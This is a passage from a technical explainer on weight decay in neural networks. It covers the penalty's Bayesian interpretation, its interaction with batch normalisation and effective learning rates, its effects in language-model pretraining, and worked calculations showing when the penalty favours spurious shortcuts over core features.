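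For networks with hidden layers, Krogh and Hertz had only a local argument. The weight settings that fit the data form a curved valley, and weak decay moves the network to the smallest weights in whichever valley it has reached. They say nobody can prove that this is the best choice in general, and defend it as a preference for simple solutions. In a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words, decay clearly lowered the squared error on new words and lowered the rate of wrong sounds by less.

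### The penalty as a prior

Statisticians reach the same penalty by a different route. Suppose that before seeing any data we expect each weight to come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with variance s², and that the labels contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². The most probable weights, given n examples, are the ones that minimise

(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) + ‖w‖²/(2s²)

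Multiplying by 2σ²/n turns this into the average squared error plus λ‖w‖², with λ = σ²/(ns²). *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing* derives the same sum as a message length. The first term measures the length needed to describe the model's errors, and the second measures the length needed to describe the weights. Minimising the total is ordinary weight decay.

Under the prior, how well the data support a feature depends on the number of photographs that contain it. If k photographs contain the tree, then f = k/n, and the tree keeps k/(k + σ²/s²) of its weight. With σ²/s² = 10, it keeps 9% if it appears in one photograph and 98% if it appears in 500, however large the dataset is, because λ falls as n grows. If an engineer instead keeps λ at 0.01 while moving from a thousand photographs to a million, the penalty becomes far stricter, and a tree in 500 photographs keeps only 5% of its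 weight.

The prior variance s² is the same for every weight, so before training, a large weight on the tree is just as plausible as a large weight on the dog. Setting a smaller s² for background features would penalize the weight on the tree more, but someone would have to know which features belong to the background.

### Weights that can shrink for free

In many modern networks, small weights don't limit what the model can compute, as the argument so far has assumed they do. Batch normalisation, a standard part of image networks, rescales each unit's signal to a fixed spread across the current batch of examples. Suppose a unit computes x_dog + 0.5 · x_tree and passes the result through such a layer. Dividing both weights by ten makes the signal ten times smaller, and the normalisation scales it back up. The output and the reliance on the tree stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor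 of 100. Because of this property, called scale invariance, weight decay doesn't rule out any feature in the layer, since shrinking the weights can make the penalty on any combination of features arbitrarily small.

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that the L2 penalty has no regularising effect when combined with normalisation. It still changes the scale of the weights, which affects the speed of learning. In a scale-invariant layer, only the direction of the weight vector matters, and a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one. Longer vectors also have smaller gradients, so under plain gradient descent the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². For Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient, it is η/‖w‖.

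Gradient and decay still balance, but the balance determines the length of the whole weight vector. Making the vector longer does not change the loss, so the gradient is always at right angles to it. Each gradient step therefore lengthens the vector slightly, as the hypotenuse of a right triangle is longer than the other sides, and decay shortens it again. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes the resulting equilibrium, where the effective learning rate is √(2ηλ) if decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step then changes the weights by about 1% of their length. Decay shrinks the weights on the dog and the tree in the same proportion, so a decay step by itself does not change their relative size.

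### Three mechanisms, and one that resembles a cost

Engineers nevertheless find that decay improves networks with batch normalisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) investigated why in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. In one of their comparisons, decay raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Applying decay to just the last layer, the only one without normalisation, made little difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the normalised layers, where the penalty cannot restrict what the network computes.

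Weight decay improved accuracy mainly by keeping the effective learning rate from falling. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues trained another network without decay, but after each pass they rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had in the network with decay. Rescaling doesn't itself change the predictions, but it kept the effective learning rate higher during training and closed almost the entire gap in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the noise that a higher effective learning rate adds to training.

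The other two mechanisms involve K-FAC, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature. One is purely technical. K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate for stability, and weight decay stops the weights from growing so large that the constant dominates the estimate.

The remaining mechanism does resemble a penalty on features. In networks without batch normalisation, weight decay under K-FAC approximately penalises the input–output Jacobian, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input. For a ResNet-32, decay reduced the squared size of the Jacobian from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC, and from 2,765 to 1,074 under ordinary stochastic gradient descent. A network that relies on the tree responds to changes in it, so a smaller Jacobian limits that reliance. But the Jacobian measures the response to the whole image, so it could also shrink because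 the network responds less to the dog.

The timing of decay is further evidence against the idea that it works by penalizing rare features. If it did, turning decay off would let those features' weights grow back, and the benefit should fade. Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, repeated an earlier experiment in which image networks had decay only during the first quarter of training. These networks did about as well as networks with decay throughout, while decay that started after the first quarter brought little benefit. They found that early decay keeps the norm of the weights small for the rest of training, so steps remain large relative to the weights. Rescaling the weights by hand roughly reproduced the effect.

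They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. The weight norm grew much less than it did with the correct labels. So a small norm in these networks doesn't mean that the network has memorised little.

D'Angelo and colleagues, whose networks reached the same norm but different test errors, drop the assumption of scale invariance. Without decay, the weights keep growing after the network fits its training data, as they did in the dog classifier, and the gradients almost vanish. Decay stops the growth, so the loss stays above zero and differences between batches keep adding noise to the weight updates. Their conjecture, still unproved, is that this noise steers training towards solutions whose outputs change little when the weights move slightly. In their experiments on small photographs, the best test errors lay along a line on which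 the product of η and λ was roughly constant, rather than at a single value of λ. A penalty on the size of the weights cannot account for this, because the minimum of L(w) + λ‖w‖² does not depend on η.

### Language models trained for one pass

Large language models usually train on most of their text only once. An accidental correlation in one batch does not come up again, so the model has little opportunity to use it, and decay has little overfitting to prevent. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for about one pass through its data, its losses on training text and on new text were nearly equal even without decay.

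Decay still lowered the final training loss, although a penalty should raise it. To find out why, researchers trained the model without decay and adjusted the learning rate so that its ratio to the weight norm, η/‖w‖, followed the same course as in a run with decay. The loss curves matched, but only when training used 32-bit numbers. In the less precise 16-bit format that is standard for language models, the runs without decay diverged, so decay also helped keep training stable.

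Their experiments were small, but newer work confirms the main result over a wider range. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs with different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio between them. Across 26 comparisons, with three optimisers and models of up to a billion parameters, the average gap between paired loss curves had a median of 0.0025 and never exceeded 0.005. Changing only the random seed produced a gap of more than 0.01. In a direct test of weight decay, a run with λ = 0 and an adjusted learning rate had a loss within 0.0048 of that of a run with λ = 0.1.

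Scale invariance cannot be the whole explanation, because language models are only partly scale-invariant. Liu and colleagues found that fixing the adjustable gains in a model's normalisation layers made the match worse, although it made the model more scale-invariant. They leave the underlying mechanism open.

Whether weight decay helps in a single pass over the data seems to depend on the set-up. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports no benefit for billion-parameter models trained once on 96 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and faster convergence without decay. It also reports that when the training data was one billion tokens repeated 96 times, decay improved the final results of diffusion models, which generate text by filling in gaps, although these models coped well with repetition anyway. For ordinary language models trained on repeated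 text, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found steady improvement as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, while the usual 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting. Repetition lets a model fit accidental patterns in the data, and decay then behaves more like the classical penalty.

### What still fades

Two models can reach the same average loss by relying on different features, so matching loss curves do not show that they have learned the same ones. For *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to four billion parameters with different decay strengths. Stronger decay made it easier for a linear classifier to identify a text's sentiment or topic from the model's activations. It also narrowed the gap between the finished model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text, which is evidence against the view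 that decay does not regularise language models at all.

Han and colleagues also examined the attention layers, where a product of two weight matrices determines how much each token draws on the others. Because this product has two weights in a row, the penalty should remove weakly supported directions completely. At λ = 1, decay roughly halved the number of directions used by one such product, but a second product kept nearly all of its directions. At the default of 0.1, almost all directions survived in the first product too. The pruning predicted by the formula therefore does occur, but mostly at strengths well above the default.

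Rare words provide a more direct test of whether weight decay sorts features by frequency. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews and varied λ. With stronger decay, the loss rose substantially on tokens that occurred only one to three times but hardly changed on the most frequent tokens. In one set of runs, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the ordinary training loss from 0.051 to 0.068, while the loss with every distinct token weighted equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. An engineer who monitors only the ordinary loss would miss most of this effect. Losses this low also mean that the models had nearly memorised the reviews, so the result is evidence about training on repeated data.

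Models can neglect rare tokens even without decay. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026), a small model was trained on artificial text with known word frequencies. With one common setting, Adam without decay gave rare tokens too little probability, and the shortfall was larger than with AdamW. Pinto and colleagues changed only the decay strength, so decay caused the increase they measured, but some of the disadvantage of rare tokens may come from the optimiser.

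Unsupported weights also shrink under AdamW. The final weights are a sum of all the training updates, each multiplied by 1 − ηλ for every step since. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used this to study how language models forget. They inserted test questions into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model, up to 144 times each, and then continued training on fresh text. After enough fresh text, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. Stronger decay made it forget sooner, and it always forgot faster than the shrinking of the updates alone would imply. It also forgot without decay, so decay speeds up forgetting but is not its only cause.

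Normalisation does not protect an old update from weight decay. It restores the scale of a layer's signal, but newer updates make up a growing share of the weights that produce the signal. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the published training settings that OLMo-7B, an open language model, had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training. For the much larger Llama 3 405B, they estimate the first 10%, assuming that λ was 0.1. An early update can still have an indirect influence, because it changed the updates that followed.

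How much a model forgot depended on the data that followed. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying fresh text, the model's advantage on the inserted questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Questions repeated evenly throughout training had the strongest lasting effect. The experiments tested only benchmark questions, but a bias in the source data reaches a model in much the same way. New examples of it appear in batch after batch, and each one renews the weight that decay has just reduced.

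## When does the weight penalty favour the shortcut?

Weight decay leaves a well-supported shortcut mostly intact. It can also make a model rely on a shortcut it would otherwise ignore, even when the core feature gives the right answer for every training example. A calculation with two features shows why.

### How a penalty adds weight to the tree

Suppose that the label y equals x_dog in every photograph, and that x_tree has a correlation of ρ with the label. Both features are +1 or −1. The model outputs w_dog · x_dog + w_tree · x_tree, and training minimises the average squared error plus λ(w_dog² + w_tree²). The average squared error is

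(1 − w_dog)² − 2ρ(1 − w_dog)w_tree + w_tree²

Setting the slope for each weight to zero gives two equations:

(1 + λ)w_dog + ρw_tree = 1

ρw_dog + (1 + λ)w_tree = ρ

Their solution is

w_dog = (1 + λ − ρ²)/((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

w_tree = ρλ/((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, as in the running example, the weights come out as follows.

| λ | w_dog | w_tree | w_tree / w_dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
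| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, the model gives the tree zero weight. Any positive λ makes the tree's weight positive, because the penalty keeps w_dog below 1, which leaves the dog's contribution short of the label. The tree correlates with this shortfall exactly as it correlates with the label, so using the tree lowers the loss.

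Using the tree also adds very little error. If we move 0.1 of the weight from the dog to the tree, the output changes only in the 5% of photographs where the two features disagree, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 0.002. The squared norm falls from 1 to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty falls by 0.018, nine times as much as the error rises.

Krogh and Hertz's formula describes the same effect. The share of a weight that remains is A/(A + λ), where A is the variance of the inputs along that weight's direction. Here the variance is 1 + ρ = 1.9 along "dog and tree together" and 1 − ρ = 0.1 along "dog without tree". At λ = 0.1, the model keeps 95% of its weight along the first direction and 50% along the second. Only the photographs where dog and tree disagree carry information about which of them determines the label. These photographs are rare, so the penalty shrinks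 what the model learns from them, as it does with any rare feature.

The weight on the tree peaks at λ = √(1 − ρ²), or 0.44 here, where the weight on the dog has fallen to one half. Beyond that point both weights shrink, so changing the tree feature changes the output less. But the ratio of the tree weight to the dog weight, ρλ/(1 − ρ² + λ), keeps rising towards ρ. This ratio matters more for a classifier, because halving both weights changes no answers. The classifier gets the dog in the fog (x_dog = 0.2, no tree) wrong once λ exceeds about 0.054.

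With a ratio below 1, the model still classifies every clear photograph correctly. That changes if the tree is a larger feature, with values of +B and −B. The tree's contribution to the output, divided by the dog's, is then

ρB²λ/(B²(1 − ρ²) + λ)

With B = 2, the quotient exceeds 1 once λ is above 0.29, and the model gets every counterexample wrong. As λ grows, it approaches ρB² = 3.6, which is also its value after the first step of gradient descent. A very strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where each is proportional to how strongly its feature is associated with the label.

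Squared error does not reward large margins, so this reliance has a different cause, as Lim and colleagues also argue.

### Large features need only small weights

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how feature size enters the penalty in general. A linear probe is a linear model that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained network. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the penalty in terms of how much each direction in the activations contributes to the output. If direction k has variance A_k and its contribution has size v_k, the squared norm is

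‖w‖² = the sum over k of v_k²/A_k

A direction with four times the variance can therefore make the same contribution with a quarter of the weight penalty. This holds for logistic regression with any fixed λ and for the minimum-norm solution that fits every training example.

The proposed remedy is whitening, which transforms the activations so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. In the dog example, the penalty then shrinks the weights on both directions by the same factor. In terms of the original features, the weight on the dog is 1/(1 + λ) and the weight on the tree is zero for any λ.

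Whitening reduces reliance on the shortcut less if the core feature is noisy. Holstege and colleagues analyse a case in which the core and spurious features have the same noise variance σ², and there are more irrelevant noise features than training examples. After whitening, the minimum-norm solution has the weights given by the two-feature formula above, with σ² in place of λ and the tree's weight divided by its size. Some reliance on the shortcut remains because it helps compensate for noise in the core feature, but making the shortcut larger no longer increases that reliance.

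On Waterbirds, whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another and the shortcut is the presence of negation words. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a "simple" feature, by which they mean one with large variance. Whitening removes the advantage of any large-variance feature, so it helps only if the shortcut is one of them.

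### Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data

Real images contain thousands of numbers instead of two. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) extends the calculation to inputs with d core numbers, such as the pixels of a boat, and d spurious numbers, such as the pixels of the background. The label is a linear function of the core numbers plus random noise.

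They measure reliance by recombining images. They keep the background of an image, replace its foreground with an unrelated one, and run the model on the result. Their measure C is the covariance between that output and the label of the original image:

C = Cov(f(new foreground, original background), original label)

If the model ignores the background, C is zero. In the two-feature example, C is ρ · w_tree, or about 0.20 at λ = 0.1.

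Without a penalty, and with enough examples to determine every weight, C is zero when averaged over the label noise. If the number of examples grows faster than d, C itself approaches zero. The fitted weights are then the true weights plus an error that comes only from the label noise, which is unrelated to the background.

With a penalty, C settles close to a calculable value when the inputs are Gaussian and both d and the number of examples n are large. The formula for this value is the many-feature version of the one for the tree, with λ replaced by a somewhat larger number, τ. When n exceeds 2d, τ is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n), so with five examples for every input number it is at most 25% larger than λ.

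Engineers usually choose the λ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this λ is positive and lies in the range where C is still rising, assuming many examples per input number and core numbers that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A small penalty improves the ordinary test loss by reducing the effect of label noise on the weights. It also shifts some weight to the background, which the ordinary test does not detect.

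In the experiment with artificial Gaussian data, C rose until λ reached about 1. With coloured handwritten digits, it rose until λ reached about 10. Around λ = 0.1, the test loss was falling while C was rising. For a fixed λ, making the background easier to use both increased C and lowered the ordinary test loss, so an engineer who looked only at the test loss would count the change as an improvement.

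### Large models behave as if they had a penalty

Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it relied on the spurious feature even with almost no weight penalty. This theory, however, predicts that turning off weight decay would remove that reliance.

They explain this with a random-features model, which has one layer of randomly chosen hidden units that never change and trains only the weights on those units' outputs. If the number of units p is much larger than the number of examples, its predictions on new inputs are nearly the same as those of a linear model with a penalty of

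λ̃ = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²p)) · λ

Here μ₁² measures the linear part of the units' activation function, and μ̃² measures the nonlinear part. The first term stays positive even when λ is zero, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty.

The extra penalty comes from the similarities the model computes between training examples. With enough random units, the similarity between two different examples is almost the same as in a linear model, but the similarity of an example to itself is larger by a constant. Each example therefore has a private component, which the model can use to fit that example's label without changing its output on any other. A new photograph shares none of these components, so its prediction depends only on the penalised linear solution.

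Bombari and Mondelli tested the formula with 2,000 examples and d = 400. With the tanh activation function, the effective penalty at λ = 0 was about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious feature. With a function much closer to linear, the effective penalty was about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappeared. The theorem assumes that the hidden units do not learn, and it covers only activation functions that are symmetric about the origin, such as tanh. This excludes ReLU, which they used in their two-layer network. The theorem is therefore only a plausible explanation for ordinary networks.

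### Memorising a few examples or many

A model that fits a label through a private component is memorising. In their follow-up on overparameterization (using models large enough to fit every training example), Sagawa and colleagues measure how much a model must memorise when it relies on each feature.

In this setup, each example has a core feature, a spurious feature and a long list of random noise features. The core feature equals the label plus noise of variance σ_core², and the spurious feature is built the same way with noise variance σ_spu². The noise features of each example form a vector of squared length about σ_noise². If the list is long enough, the vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so putting weight along one vector changes the output almost only on that example. Raising the output on one example by m in this way adds about m²/σ_noise² to the squared weight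 norm.

We can calculate the weight penalty for 1,000 photographs with 50 counterexamples, assuming that the tree is always clearly visible and the dog's shape has noise of variance σ_noise² = 1.

- A model that uses only the tree, with a weight of 1, gives every majority photograph a margin of 1. Each counterexample has a margin of −1, and memorising it means raising the margin by 2, at a cost of 4. The squared norm is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.
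- A model that uses only the dog, with a weight of 1, leaves about half of all the photographs with a margin below 1. The squared shortfall, averaged over all the photographs, is 0.5. The squared norm is therefore about 1 + 1,000 × 0.5 = 501.

Choosing the best weight in each case lowers the totals to about 191 for the shortcut and 463 for the dog, so the shortcut's total is still less than half the dog's. In this comparison, the dog has the lower total only when counterexamples make up more than roughly 13% of the photographs. The actual minimum-norm solution can also mix the two features.

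Sagawa and colleagues prove two general bounds of this kind. In the first, n_min is the number of counterexamples. Some model that ignores the core feature and still fits every example has

‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂n_min/σ_noise²

Every model that ignores the spurious feature and still fits every example has

‖w‖² ≥ γ₃n/σ_noise²

where n is the number of all training examples and the γ's are constants. The cost of the shortcut grows with the minority, and the cost of the noisy core feature grows with the whole dataset.

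Their main theorem extends the comparison to models that use both features. It states that the minimum-norm solution has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with high probability, under these conditions:

- counterexamples make up at most 1 in 2,001 training examples, but number at least 100;
- the core feature's noise variance is at least 1;
- the shortcut's noise variance is at most 1/(16 ln(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples;
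- σ_noise² is at most n_maj/360,000, which keeps memorising expensive;
- the list of noise features is sufficiently long.

The proof first shows that the minimum-norm solution can memorise at most 1 in 200 majority examples. Because the core feature is noisy, a model that did not use the shortcut would have to memorise a much larger share. The minimum-norm solution must therefore use the shortcut.

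These conditions are extreme. The first two numbers together require a training set of at least 200,100 examples, and counterexamples are about a hundred times rarer than in Waterbirds. The theorem shows that the effect can be severe, but not how large it would be in an ordinary dataset.

This analysis concerns the limit as λ approaches zero, where logistic regression gives the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent without a penalty eventually reaches the same solution, up to scale. Giving the counterexamples more weight in the loss does not change the solution, because it depends only on which examples the model must fit. Extra weight on the counterexamples does help a model without noise features, because such a model cannot memorise examples. Sagawa and colleagues show that, for one choice of the other settings, such a model has a worst-group error below one quarter with unlimited data.

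### What happened as models grew

Sagawa and colleagues checked this account with simulations in which 10% of 3,000 examples were counterexamples. Each example had 100 core numbers with a noise variance of 100 and 100 spurious numbers with a noise variance of 1. They trained random-features classifiers of different sizes and gave each group equal total weight in the loss. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the training data. Worst-group error levelled off at about 55% for the largest models, although their average error was lower.

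This pattern changed with the data as the memorisation argument predicts. Larger models did better on the worst group too when the researchers either replaced the spurious signal with noise or made the majority and minority groups equal in size. When they varied how noisy the spurious numbers were, increasing model size was harmful only if those numbers were at least as informative as the core numbers.

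On images, again with equal total weight for each group, they found the following.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | narrowest ResNet-10 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | wide ResNet-10 | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | enough random features to fit all the data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

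The small models did better on the worst group partly because they could not fit it perfectly. Without the extra weight on small groups, however, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Small models, too, use the shortcut if it lowers the average loss. The memorisation argument is therefore a better explanation of why reweighting stops working in large models than of why ordinary training picks up shortcuts.

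The argument also assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature. This is doubtful for many photographs of animals, which a person can identify without looking at the background. Sagawa and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a core feature is accurate but needs large weights.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues analyse what they call a geometric skew, in which using the shortcut reduces the weight norm even though the core feature determines every label.

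Suppose that a few of the photographs with a tree show a dog in light fog, with x_dog = 0.25, and that a few of the treeless scenes without a dog have x_dog = −0.25. In all the others x_dog is 1 or −1, including every counterexample. The sign of x_dog still gives the right label everywhere. But a model that uses only the dog needs w_dog = 4 to reach a margin of 1 on the foggy photographs, which gives a squared norm of 16. If it also uses the tree, the conditions are

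0.25 · w_dog + w_tree ≥ 1 (foggy photographs in the majority)

w_dog − w_tree ≥ 1 (counterexamples)

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_dog = 1.6 and w_tree = 0.6, with a squared norm of only 2.92. On a new photograph of a dog in fog without a tree, the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model misclassifies it. Adding one such photograph to the training set would return the minimum-norm solution to w_dog = 4 and w_tree = 0.

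The foggy photographs appear in the majority because a large group is more likely to contain difficult examples than a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They converted each handwritten digit into a long list of random features and computed the smallest weights that classified the digits with a margin of 1. The norm of these weights grew with the number of images, both for the digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. They suspect that larger samples contain more unusual examples, but they observed the pattern without proving it.

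Let M be the smallest norm with which the core feature alone can fit the whole dataset, and m the smallest norm with which it can fit just the minority. With a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, their theorem says approximately that

1 − 2√(m/M) ≤ w_tree ≤ M/m − 1

When counterexamples are very rare, m is much smaller than M, and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the tree then lowers a photograph's margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, m equals M and the upper bound is zero.

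The lower bound follows from comparing two costs. A model can use the tree for the majority and the core feature for the minority with a norm of at most √(1 + 4m²). Alternatively, if w_tree is below 1, the core feature must supply the remaining margin of 1 − w_tree on every majority photograph and even more on the minority, which takes a norm of at least (1 − w_tree)M. The minimum-norm solution cannot cost more than the first model, so

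w_tree ≥ 1 − √(1 + 4m²)/M

In the foggy example, M is 4 and m is 1, which gives a lower bound of 0.44. The actual value is 0.6. The simplified bound above gives zero, so it is useful for finding the direction of the effect but not for estimating its size.

The theorem assumes a linear model whose core and spurious features are separate inputs and are independent given the label. The evidence for deep networks is indirect. When Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images and changed its relation to the class at test time, a ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more. They argue that the ResNet also needs a larger norm to fit more of the images.

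Many weak shortcuts can have the same effect as a strong one. Suppose the background contains 100 independent features, each of which agrees with the label in 75% of the photographs. Giving each a weight of 0.02 produces an average margin of 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1, with a squared norm of 0.04. Reaching the same margin with the dog alone requires a squared norm of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when there are enough such features to classify every training example, the ratio of their combined weight to the core feature's weight grows at least in proportion to the square root of their number.

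*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) states the rule behind these cases, which is that training favours a shortcut if using it gives a lower loss within a fixed limit on the weight norm. The paper proposes pushing all examples towards the same margin, because relying on the tree gives majority photographs a larger margin than counterexamples. In its linear analysis, this leaves only the core feature if the model is not overparameterized. The guarantee no longer holds in an overparameterized model, because many solutions can give every example the same margin.

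### When the shortcut costs more

The same comparison of norms can also favour the core feature. If every dog is clearly visible, the minimum-norm solution ignores the tree, as it did in the original dog example. A very faint shortcut is also expensive. If the tree in the foggy example has values of ±0.1 instead of ±1, its contribution to the output falls from 0.6 to about 0.14, because a larger contribution would need too large a weight. (One explanation of why networks may drop shortcuts late in training also starts from the idea that the shortcut has the larger norm.)

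Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found that linear probes can learn shortcuts that require large weights. They trained probes to read a quantity from a network's activations, such as a person's birth year from those of Llama-2-7B, an open language model. A probe can predict the birth year from a direction in the activations that the language model does not use. The core direction is the one that affects the model's answer, and the others are spurious.

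If we measure the activations along directions that are uncorrelated with one another, a probe with squared error and an L2 penalty gives each one the weight

covariance with the target/(variance + λ)

Emneby and colleagues sum the errors instead of averaging them, so their λ is n times as large as the one used here. Without a penalty, a direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. With λ = 0.01, its weight falls to about 0.1. The weight of a direction with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 barely changes, from 0.5 to 0.495. When the small covariance is just a coincidence in the sample, the penalty suppresses an accidental feature, as engineers hope weight decay will.

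Emneby and colleagues tested whether a probe's direction affected the language model's output by running the model on one person's name and replacing the activation along that direction with its value for another person. They then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. With the unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. With the best penalty, it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically for this test.

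A small transformer trained on artificial sequences gave a similar result. There, the unpenalised probe put 91.5% of its squared weight on a direction with almost no variance. In both networks, the benefit of the penalty peaked and then declined as λ increased.

This does not show that penalties generally find the core feature. Emneby and colleagues prove only that an unpenalised probe can put large weights on spurious directions with little variance. A penalty would also shrink the weight on a core direction with little variance. The spurious directions in their probes varied very little, but the background of a photograph often varies a great deal, so a model can use it with small weights that incur little penalty.

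They also had to choose λ by testing the effect on the network, because prediction error could be misleading. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the best penalised probe's error on held-out sequences, yet changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect. Choosing λ by held-out error would have made the penalty too weak for the transformer, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's regressions it leads to a penalty that increases reliance on the shortcut.

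## Why can a shortcut that predicts every training label survive weight decay?

Suppose every training photograph of a dog contains a tree and no other photograph does. The two minority groups (dogs without trees and trees without dogs) are then empty, and a tree detector gives the right label as often as a dog detector. Both have the same training loss, and both do well on held-out photographs from the same source. Which one the model learns depends on the weight penalty and the course of training.

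In a small class, a shortcut can match every label by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calculates that an irrelevant yes-or-no property takes the same value in all n examples of a class with probability 2^(1−n). For ten dogs, that is 1 in 512. A perfect predictor must also take the opposite value in every photograph without a dog. In a large dataset, the match usually comes from the source of the data, which may still contain counterexamples that the sample missed. If one dog in 1,000 appears without a tree, a sample of 1,000 dogs has a 37% chance of including no such dog.

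### How the smallest weights divide the output

As before, x_dog is +1 or −1 and x_tree is +B or −B. In the training data x_tree now always equals B · x_dog, so the model's output is

(w_dog + B · w_tree) · x_dog

Any weights with w_dog + B · w_tree = 1 fit the labels exactly. To find the minimum-norm solution, we replace w_dog by 1 − B · w_tree in the squared norm and set the slope to zero, which gives

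w_dog = 1/(1 + B²)

w_tree = B/(1 + B²)

The tree supplies B · w_tree = B²/(1 + B²) of the output.

| B | w_dog | w_tree | Tree's share of the output | Output for a dog without a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 90% | −0.8 |

The solution uses both features because the penalty squares the weights, so two moderate weights give a smaller penalty than one large one. With B = 3, the squared norm is 1 using only the dog feature, 0.111 using only the tree feature, and 0.1 using both.

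If someone paints over the background so that x_tree is 0, the output for a dog drops from 1 to w_dog. With B = 3 that is 0.1, which is still barely on the correct side of 0. A dog in an open field has x_tree = −B, and the output is (1 − B²)/(1 + B²). At B = 1 the two features cancel and the output is 0. When B is above 1 the output is negative, so the model misses every dog in an open field and wrongly detects a dog in every wood without one.

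Weight decay does favour the dog over the tree when the dog is the larger signal. Each feature's contribution to the output is proportional to its squared size, so a small tree in the distance, with B = 1/3, supplies only a tenth of the output, and the model handles dogs without trees well. The dog's share also grows if the network detects it through several features. If ears, muzzle and tail each register with size 1, together they supply 75% of the output and a tree of size 1 supplies 25%.

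Repeating a shortcut feature in the input helps it survive in the same way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes grid-world agents meant to reach a piece of cheese, which usually lies on a dish. The standard input has one channel for the cheese's position and six identical channels for the dish's. In the minimum-norm calculation, six copies of a feature act like one feature with B² = 6, which would supply 86% of the output. Agents trained on randomly generated levels were fairly robust with one dish channel but pursued the dish much more often with several. These agents saw a few levels where the cheese and dish were apart, so the results match the calculation only qualitatively.

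### What a stronger penalty changes

With squared error and a penalty of strength λ, the weights are

w_dog = 1/(1 + B² + λ)

w_tree = B/(1 + B² + λ)

As λ increases, both weights shrink, but w_tree/w_dog stays equal to B. With B = 3, raising λ from nearly zero to 10 halves w_dog to 0.05 and w_tree to 0.15. The output for a dog without a tree moves from −0.8 to −0.4, so the model still misclassifies the image. Unlike the earlier example, this training set has no counterexamples whose influence the penalty could weaken, so no choice of λ changes any of the classifier's answers.

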